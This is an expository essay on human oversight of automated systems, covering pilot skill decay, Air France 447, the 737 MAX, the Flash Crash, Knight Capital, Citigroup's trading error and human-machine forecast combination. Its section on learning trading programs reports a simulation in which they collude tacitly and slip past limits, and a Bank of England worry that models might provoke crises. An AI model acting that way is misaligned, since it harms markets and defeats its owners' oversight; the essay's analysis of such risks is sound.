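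| All airspeeds wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed every failure, which is better monitoring than the laboratory experiments would suggest. They had more trouble responding. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half the pilots triggered the stall warning no more than twice, but the other half triggered it between four and 13 times. On the first warning, 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

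Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they inferred the loss from what the pilots said about their original training. Some of the pilots may never have been good at these tasks. An experiment they cite, published by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in 1971, partly addresses this problem. The researchers trained pilots to a known standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control had declined little, while their memory for procedures and awareness of position had declined significantly. But going four months without flying is different from flying with a computer for years.

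A pilot's attention during the flight may matter as much as formal practice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the skill of doing it themselves. But the study had only 16 pilots, and those who found the tasks hard may instead have been less inclined to follow the computer in the first place.

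The finding that pilots retain their manual flying skills may not hold for later generations. All 16 pilots said they had practised extensively without automation when they learned to fly. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to pilots who get less of this practice early in training, the generation Bainbridge worried about. Medical researchers have since raised a similar question about doctors who work with AI.

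### Air France 447

The pilots in Casner's simulator knew they were taking part in an experiment. On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 faced the same failure, a loss of reliable airspeed readings, over the Atlantic at night. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew, according to *Update on investigation* (2011) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls.

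Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight computers rejected the conflicting readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections. In normal operation, the computers would have stopped a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

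The official sequence, which BEA (2012) set out in its final report, took less than four and a half minutes.

| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
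| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning returns and keeps sounding. The pilot flying adds thrust but continues to hold the nose up. |
| about 2:11 | about 1 min | The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet, 3,000 above its cruising altitude, and starts to fall. |
| 2:11:42 | 97 s | The captain comes back into the cockpit. At about this moment, the stall warning stops. |
| about 2:12:15 | about 130 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
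| 2:13:32 | 207 s | The pilot flying says that they are approaching 10,000 feet. |
| 2:14:28 | 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea. All 228 people on board die. |

According to the May 2011 findings in *New findings*, a post on a pilots' forum, the speed readings on Air France 447 disagreed for less than a minute, and the engines responded to commands throughout. The crew needed only to keep the nose and thrust at roughly their cruise settings until the probes cleared. Instead, the pilot flying stalled a sound aircraft. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the crew failed to diagnose the stall and so never made the inputs needed to recover.

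The stall warning was misleading. The computers rejected readings of the wing's angle to the air whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its deepest. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the warning to return, which could easily have made the correction seem wrong.

Bainbridge's argument fits this sequence closely. The automation handed over control without notice, in a situation the co-pilots had not practised, and they had seconds to work out what it had been doing. Air France crews had also reported the same icing fault repeatedly in 2008 and 2009, though, and those flights had not ended in disaster. Flight 447 shows how the human backup can fail, but one accident is not enough to estimate how often it does.

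French courts have spent years considering who was responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, in stages listed by Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, a higher chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. The trial court found some imprudence by the companies but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). After a new hearing in late 2025, the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

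In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris found that Air France had not trained its pilots adequately for this situation or learned from its crews' earlier reports. It also found that Airbus had underestimated the danger of the technical fault and been slow to tell airlines about it. Airbus had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident, although experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The court thought a single early message giving the cause of the failure would have helped the crew respond correctly. It rejected the defence's argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

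Airbus said it would take the legal questions to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and its *AF447 Flight* (2026) notes that the verdict contradicted the earlier decisions. Air France also announced an appeal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts the ruling with the BEA's report, which concentrated on the pilots' actions. The ruling and the report can be reconciled, because the pilots did mishandle the aircraft and the companies had done too little to prepare them for the one part of the job that automation had left them.

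### Confused modes and a four-second assumption

Automation can also stop performing a task without the crew realising it. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying the plane was experienced but new to the 777, and an instructor sat in the other seat. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the captain had to judge the descent largely by eye.

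The aircraft was too high. The captain selected an autopilot mode meant for changing altitude, but the target altitude on the panel was the one for an abandoned landing, which was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. The captain disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, pulling the levers back also put the automatic throttle into a state called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the speed, although the pilots thought it did.

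The target approach speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103 before the crew's late attempt to climb away took effect, and its tail struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. US investigators blamed the crew's handling and poor monitoring of the speed. They also criticised the complexity of the automatic throttle and the way Boeing and Asiana had explained it, and noted that Asiana encouraged pilots to make full use of automation and do little flying by hand.

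A speed of 137 knots is easy to check, and three pilots could see the display. The failure resembles the one Parasuraman and colleagues produced in the laboratory. The crew were doing a demanding task by hand and believed that a reliable machine was handling another.

Boeing relied too heavily on pilots when it designed the 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and Boeing left the function out of the pilots' manual. If MCAS activated when it should not, pilots were supposed to recognise a familiar problem, unwanted movement of the tail surface that trims the aircraft, and follow the existing procedure. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that they would begin to respond within about four seconds.

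In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim system, activated in error. US investigators later found that Boeing's tests of pilots' responses had left out the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, those warnings began almost immediately after take-off. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots countered it repeatedly until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. The evening before, another crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

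The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about the first accident when they had the same problem in March 2019. They too switched off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently turned the electric trim back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

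The two crashes are evidence that a weak assumption about people can make a dangerous machine failure appear manageable in a safety calculation. Neither is good evidence of skill decay, since the Lion Air pilots had to diagnose a system they had never heard of, and the Ethiopian pilots remembered the main step of the procedure. Boeing's redesign relies less on the pilots. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

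### Why fewer accidents do not settle it

Defenders of automated cockpits have a strong counterargument in aviation's safety record. If automation had made pilots dangerously unreliable, flying should have become more dangerous, but it has become much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

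This is decisive evidence against the claim that automation has done more harm than good. The gains from autopilots, collision warnings, and better engines and procedures have far outweighed any loss of pilots' skills, which is reason enough for an airline to keep using its flight management systems.

The record does not show that the human backup works, because the accident rate combines two quantities. If h is how often the equipment leaves a crew with a dangerous problem and f is the share of those problems that the crew fails to solve, then

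accidents per flight = h × f

Suppose that crews once faced 100 such problems per million flights and failed to solve 2 per cent of them, resulting in two accidents. Better equipment then cuts the number of problems to five, but crews have less practice and fail to solve 10 per cent. Accidents fall from two to 0.5 per million flights, even though crews are five times as likely to fail when a problem occurs. These figures are invented, but real accident rates are as consistent with a decline in crews' skill as with an improvement.

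To separate the two, safety researchers would need to count the dangerous problems that crews solved, and PARC/CAST found few data sources that record them. The distinction still matters in practice. People can judge whether airliners are safe from the overall rate, but anyone who wants to make a new machine acceptable by putting a person in charge of it needs to know f, which they cannot get from aviation's safety record.

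*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the reasoning behind f. It argues that engineers treat variation in what people do as a liability that training, procedures and automation should control, although few of those measures would work unless people adapted them to circumstances. The crew of Qantas 32, for example, refused to transfer fuel when their checklists called for it. But the same freedom let the pilot of Flight 447 hold the nose up. The objection is a good reason not to remove people from the cockpit, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often they will succeed.

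### What practice can restore

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Airline regulators have gradually moved towards similar policies. In 2013 the FAA urged US airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Since 2019 it has required simulator training in full stalls, recovery from unusual attitudes and manual flight with unreliable airspeed, the problem that the crew of Flight 447 failed to handle.

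Casner's results suggest that the kind of hand-flying matters. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. In this mode, pilots control the plane by hand but follow cues that a computer has calculated. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough to maintain the skill of scanning the instruments, and recommended some practice with both aids off. However, even that practice would mostly help the skill the pilots had retained best.

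Ordinary refresher training looks less promising for the thinking skills. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse the same few failures. An experiment Casner and two colleagues published a year earlier supports this. Airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they had trained for them, but more slowly and much less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise.

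Less predictable training seems to help. In a simulator experiment published in 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised with varied and unexpected control problems dealt better with a new surprise than pilots who had practised a predictable series. The experiment tested pilots soon after training, so it does not show how much of the benefit would remain after months of routine flights, when an airline would need it.

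Training can do less about attention. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth found that urging people to be attentive had no effect, while a break, an interruption or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. In the 1993 experiment, people caught more failures when the reliability of the automation kept changing. But nobody would make an autopilot less reliable to keep the crew attentive, and Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system with artificial failures. Simulators avoid that problem, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals detect more of them even after the signals become rare.

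Some of the most useful remedies are changes to the machine. Bainbridge asked for automatic systems that fail obviously, and for alarms that help the operator find the cause instead of adding more flashing lights. The Paris court thought Flight 447 should have had a single explanatory message. That would have saved the crew part of the diagnosis, which is where the pilots in Casner's simulator had the most trouble.

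No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. For those faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving methods instead of fixed responses, since written procedures could never cover every possibility. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

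## The view that people keep the goals, the limits and the responsibility

A trading program leaves no time for the problem-solving that Bainbridge wanted operators to learn. It can send thousands of orders before a person has read the first line of an alert, so nobody can approve each one. Trading firms have instead moved most human decisions to before and after the trading. People exercise supervisory control mostly in advance, when they choose the strategy and decide how much the firm may lose, and they answer for the result afterwards. While a program is trading, they can stop it, and an exchange can stop a whole market.

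The case for this arrangement starts from speed. If a faulty program builds up positions at a rate v, and people need a time t to stop it, the firm ends up with

exposure = v × t

Suppose that the firm instead builds in a limit L and the software rejects any order that would exceed it. Then

exposure ≤ L

The second line does not contain t, so it no longer matters how quickly people react or whether their attention has wandered. People still chose L, but they had time to think when they chose it.

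As machines improve, people may also keep setting loss limits for longer than they keep making evaluations. Two firms with identical forecasts can sensibly set different limits, because one has more capital or more cautious owners. Neither firm can work out from a better forecast how much it should be willing to lose. In chess, by contrast, each improvement in the engine leaves its human partner fewer errors to correct.

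### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that October, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of its summary.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, using both manual orders and algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it chose an algorithm whose only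 target was to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The algorithm sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes.

Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose two firms pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times in a minute. Volume rises by 10,000, and the algorithm sells another 900 contracts in the next minute, although no new buyer wants to keep them. High-frequency firms did something similar that afternoon, trading more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 but adding only about 200 to their holdings.

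By then the E-Mini had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and the orders waiting to buy it had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 a safety function at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the mutual fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

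CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders place the orders that led to the recovery. It has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it. According to its testimony, the futures stopped falling at the pause, while shares, whose market had no such function, kept falling. One episode can't rule out that buyers returned because the price was low enough. Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate a crash. The pause's designers had made their judgment long before, when they decided what kind of fall should trigger it.

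The choice of algorithm was only part of the cause. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Longer-term investors, including the fund company, sold a net total of over 80,000, while other longer-term investors bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm's sales, these investors would have bought more than they sold if everyone else had acted the same way. That is doubtful, because some of them probably bought only because the price had dropped. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

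### When the traders took over

The worst prices came after the pause, in individual shares, and human decisions played a large part in them. Many trading firms had their own automatic stops, which gave traders and risk managers time to assess the situation before going on. Gregg Berman's *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) reports that market participants, in interviews lasting several hours each, told the SEC they did not know whether prices were really moving that fast or their data was wrong. They could not trade on bad data, and they did not necessarily want to trade if the prices were real.

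Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares they traded. Many others withdrew altogether. Withdrawing was prudent for a single firm, especially as the exchanges might later cancel a purchase and leave the firm with only the matching sale. But so many firms withdrew at once that hardly anyone was left to buy. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a large and stable company, were down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later. Berman calculated that $25 million of purchases at the earlier price would have absorbed the selling, but buyers across the whole market did not provide that much.

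In a few hundred securities, the only bids left for orders to sell at any price were stub quotes. These are placeholder prices, such as one cent, that market makers posted because they had to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

Berman compared the private stops to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half stays seated, so many people can't see. The exchange's pause had stopped everyone in the E-Mini at once, but the firms' stops began and ended at different times. No trader or risk manager was responsible for considering what would happen if everyone else also withdrew.

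### Bands, pauses and cancelled trades

Regulators responded with limits that applied across all US exchanges. Under a trial that began in June 2010, every exchange paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. Price bands replaced this rule from 2013. For most large companies, they forbid trades more than 5 per cent above or below the average price over the last five minutes, so a share averaging $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the market in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. Separate circuit breakers stop the entire share market when the S&P 500 has fallen 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020.

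Trading pauses can also add to market confusion. On 24 August 2015, the price bands set off almost 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, by the SEC's count. A fund that holds many shares is hard to price when several of them are not trading, so the pauses made that morning more confusing. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

A third safeguard is that people can cancel trades after they happen. On the evening of the Flash Crash, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades as clearly erroneous because their prices were 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40. An investor whose $40 share had sold for $15 got it back, while one who had sold at $17 did not. No algorithm could have derived that threshold from market data, because choosing it meant deciding how to divide losses between careless sellers and lucky buyers. However,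 traders told the SEC that uncertainty about cancellations made them less willing to buy in a falling market, and in September 2010 the agency approved more objective rules that firms could know in advance.

Holding people responsible also requires a record of what happened. SEC staff started collecting order data from the exchanges in June 2010 and did not have it in one database until mid-August. Berman asked whether markets had become so fast and complex that only the most sophisticated firms could monitor their own trading, and he thought the answer might be yes for many firms.

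### Knight Capital

The limits that matter most to a single firm are the ones it sets itself. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to screen them first. Their controls must reject any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, or that appears to be a mistake or a duplicate. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

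Knight Capital was subject to this rule on 1 August 2012, when a software fault cost it more than $460 million. At the time, it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, describes how the fault arose.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It updated the program for a service that the New York Stock Exchange was due to start that day. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In late July 2012 a technician copying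 the new code to Knight's eight servers missed one, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

When the market opened, marked orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

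People had several chances to prevent or limit this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the program and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening at 9:30, senior employees saw a huge position growing in one account. Their monitoring screen gave no alarms, lagged when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Technicians then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

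The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the position would have passed the limit in about a second. A person watching the screen could not have stopped the orders in time, but a simple automatic check could have. The Knight case is therefore strong evidence for hard limits and against relying on someone to watch.

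The Knight case is less encouraging about responsibility. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing that it did not meet the rule's requirements. It stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. According to the SEC, the reviews behind these signatures did not cover what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

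Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of the $460 million it had already lost, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The risk of such a loss already gave the firm a strong reason to be careful, so the threat of a fine could add little. The firm needed someone who understood the system well enough to see the danger, and requiring a signature does not ensure that the person signing has that understanding.

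### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London made a mistake that tested both warnings and hard limits on the same order. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth several thousand dollars, so the basket came to $444 billion.

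The trader checked the total, but that field depended on an outside price feed that was not working, and the software had put in a price of −1. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety, reports that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft warnings, which a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings together without scrolling down. Another window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

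| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading program | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A European share index fell about 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost $48 million.

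The hard blocks stopped every order that triggered them, but the soft warnings stopped none. The people assigned to monitor trading did little better. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the covering team phoned other desks and read the news to find the cause. A second group's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That group e-mailed its concerns 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

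The trader found the mistake eleven minutes after sending the order, when a risk screen showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing fast, instead of the expected holding of just over $1 billion. The 711 warnings had listed limits that individual orders exceeded. The risk screen gave a single number that the trader could compare with a clear expectation, and the trader noticed the difference at once.

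The blocks that worked were also badly set. Citigroup allowed up to $2 billion for each share in a basket and had no hard limit on the basket as a whole, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped the whole basket. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15 per cent. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls in the preceding years. Together the two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million.

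Within two weeks Citigroup set the London basket limit at $4 billion. A hard limit has to allow the largest legitimate trade the desk may want to make, and $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader had intended to sell. A slip that turned $58 million into $3 billion would not be blocked. For orders under the limit, the bank still depends on a person reading a warning, which is a good reason to show few warnings and to put the total first.

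### The brokers on the floor

People set limits on automated trading and clean up after it, and some evidence suggests that they also improve prices. The New York Stock Exchange is the only US stock exchange that still has a trading floor, where brokers handle some orders in person. The floor closed on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020), reopened on 26 May. During the closure, electronic trading continued without the floor brokers.

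Markets were in turmoil that March, so a simple comparison of before and after would have blamed the closure for the effects of the pandemic. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used a control group of stocks to separate the two:

effect = (change in floor-traded stocks) − (change in control stocks)

Suppose the average pricing error (the gap between a share's price and an estimate of its underlying value) rises from 10 to 15 cents in the control group and from 10 to 15.5 cents in the floor-traded stocks. The closure then accounts for half a cent, or about 3 per cent of the 15 cents expected without it.

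The real estimates were similar in size. Without the trading floor, pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. Roesch says this is because brokers share information face to face that electronic systems do not carry, and because clients can give a broker some latitude in handling an order. The researchers also tested the explanation about face-to-face information using two partial reopenings of the floor, which differed in who could return and under what conditions.

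This is good evidence that the trading floor added something in the spring of 2020, as long as the two groups of stocks would otherwise have moved in parallel. That assumption is less certain because the crisis hit some industries much harder than others. The effect is also small, and because it measures what people add to a mostly automated market, it does not show that a broker's judgment beats an algorithm's.

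Another study of the same closure, *Vestigial Tails?* (2021), found evidence that floor brokers can also make prices worse. It examined the closing auction, which sets the day's final price. In New York, floor brokers may submit orders to this auction later than anyone else. Closing prices there were more likely to reverse afterwards than on Nasdaq, which has no such brokers, and the study traced the stronger reversals to large last-minute orders. Evidence from the closure suggested that the floor was the cause. The two findings can both be right if brokers improve prices during the day and distort some of them at the close. The distortion would then come more from a privilege in the exchange's rules than from anything the brokers know.

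The exchange published its own study in May 2020, which found that floor traders reduced volatility and saved investors millions of dollars a day. Because the exchange sells access to the floor, the university researchers' results deserve more weight. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* adds that the closure had not significantly reduced the exchange's market share, so its customers apparently did not miss the brokers enough to leave.

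### Funds and analysts

Systematic hedge funds trade by rules with little or no daily human intervention, while managers make the decisions in discretionary funds. In *Man vs. Machine*, a study of hedge funds from 1996 to 2014, Campbell Harvey, Sandy Rattray and two colleagues found that the two kinds performed about equally well after adjusting for risk. Harvey advised Man Group, an investment company that sells systematic funds, and his co-authors worked there. They wrote the study partly to argue that investors had no good reason to avoid such funds, and equal performance was enough to support that argument.

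Discretionary funds should have done better than systematic ones if day-to-day human judgment were worth a great deal, and worse if it were harmful. But people design the rules of a systematic fund and decide when to replace them, so the comparison is between judgment applied to each trade and judgment applied in advance. The figures stop in 2014, before most of the recent progress in AI.

The average may hide a division of labour. In a study of US equity funds, the economist Simona Abis found that discretionary managers concentrated on companies with less information available. Cao, Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), which compared the forecasts of an AI analyst they had built with those of professional stock analysts. The program learned from company reports, industry trends and economic data, and it beat most of the analysts.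 It did best where information was plentiful and public. People did better on companies in financial distress and on those whose value lay in assets like patents and brands, which accounts describe poorly.

The researchers then gave the program the human forecasts as an additional input. The combined model beat 57.8 per cent of the analysts' forecasts and outperformed the program alone in most years, they wrote in *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (IR Impact, 2023). It also made far fewer extreme errors. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find such synergy on average in their research on human-AI combinations.

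The difference may come from how the study combined the analysts with the program. A person in a centaur can override the program's correct answers. In this study, the analysts supplied information but could not override the program, which learned how much weight to give them and could ignore them where they had been unreliable. The result therefore supports using human analysts as a source of evidence, but gives little reason to let them make the final decision.

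How long this contribution will last is uncertain. An earlier version of the study by Cao and colleagues found that the program's advantage shrank as analysts gained access to new kinds of data and to AI tools at their firms. But the study first circulated in 2021, and its program could not read a contract or question a company's managers as current language models can. Much of what then counted as human knowledge about patents and brands is in documents that a newer model could use.

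### Programs that learn inside the limits

The safeguards adopted after 2010 depend on people being able to describe in advance what a program must not do. This is easier when people wrote the program's strategy themselves. A program trained by reinforcement learning finds a strategy by trial and error, and it may find one that nobody thought to forbid.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed how this could happen in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They let several learning programs with private information trade in a simulated market. The programs came to earn cartel-like profits, above what competition should allow, although they did not communicate and no one had designed them to cooperate. In some conditions, they held back because they had learned that trading aggressively led the others to do the same. In others, each program mistakenly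 learned from a few early losses to avoid aggressive trading, and they all profited because they shared this mistake. The simulated market was much simpler than a real one, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

None of the safeguards against runaway orders would catch this. Each trade can be a normal size at a normal price, and every account can stay within its limit. Laws against price-fixing usually apply only where there is an agreement, and here there is none. The owners would see a program meeting the goal they gave it of making money.

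In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell together under stress. It also considered whether a model could learn that market crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Price bands and circuit breakers could slow such a crisis once it had begun. To prevent one, the firm would need to write "do not profit by destabilising the market" into the program's goal in a form the program could follow, and supervisors would need a way to tell from millions of ordinary-looking trades whether the program had followed it.

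## When a weaker judge can still improve a stronger machine

The first disagreement among the five views is over whether a person who judges worse than a machine can still improve its decisions. Admirers of centaurs think so, while people who expect the human contribution to fall to nothing think this becomes impossible once the machine is good enough. Both outcomes are algebraically possible, depending on how far the person's mistakes differ from the machine's and whether the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

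### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a person and a machine each estimate a number, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the value of a share. Both are unbiased, which means that their errors average out to zero. Let m be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the machine's error, h that of the person's, and r the correlation between the two errors. If the errors have no linear relationship, r is 0, and if they always rise and fall together, r is 1. A combined estimate gives the person a weight w and the machine the rest:

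combined = (1 − w) × machine + w × person

The variance of its error, which is the average squared error, is

V(w) = (1 − w)²m² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rmh

V is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero. Half of that slope is

−(1 − w)m² + wh² + (1 − 2w)rmh = 0

and solving for w gives the best weight on the person:

w = (m² − rmh) / (m² + h² − 2rmh)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The numerator is m(m − rh), which is positive only if r is below m/h. The table sets the machine's error at 1.

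| Person's error (h) | Correlation (r) | Limit on r (m/h) | Best weight on the person | Cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | about 0.01 | about 1% |

A person whose errors are twice as large as the machine's can therefore improve the result noticeably if the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the correlation between them reaches 0.5, the person's judgment should get no weight. A person whose errors are ten times as large as the machine's is hardly worth consulting, even if the errors are unrelated.

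Above the limit, the formula gives the person's opinion a negative weight. With h = 2 and r = 0.8, the best weight is −⅓, and the variance again falls by 20 per cent. The person makes an exaggerated version of the machine's mistake, so the best estimate moves away from the person's opinion. A statistician could use this, but people who ask for a second opinion don't normally intend to move away from it.

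People can also make the combined judgment worse by giving their own too much weight. In the first row of the table, any human weight above 0.4 makes the combination worse than the machine alone, and equal weights raise the variance by 25 per cent. In the last row the limit is about 0.02, and a weight of just 0.1 raises the variance by 81 per cent. Weak judges therefore need to know how inaccurate they are, which is a good reason to let past results set the weight, as the stock-forecasting program did when it learned how far to rely on human analysts.

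Learning from the machine may not help, either. Suppose that training cuts the person's error from 2 to 1.25 but raises the correlation from 0 to 0.8. At that error the limit on r is also 0.8, so the best weight falls from 0.2 to zero even though the person is now a much better judge. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which four elite grandmasters improved after studying ideas extracted from AlphaZero. The experiment measured how well they played, but not whether they also picked up the program's blind spots.

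### Weather forecasters

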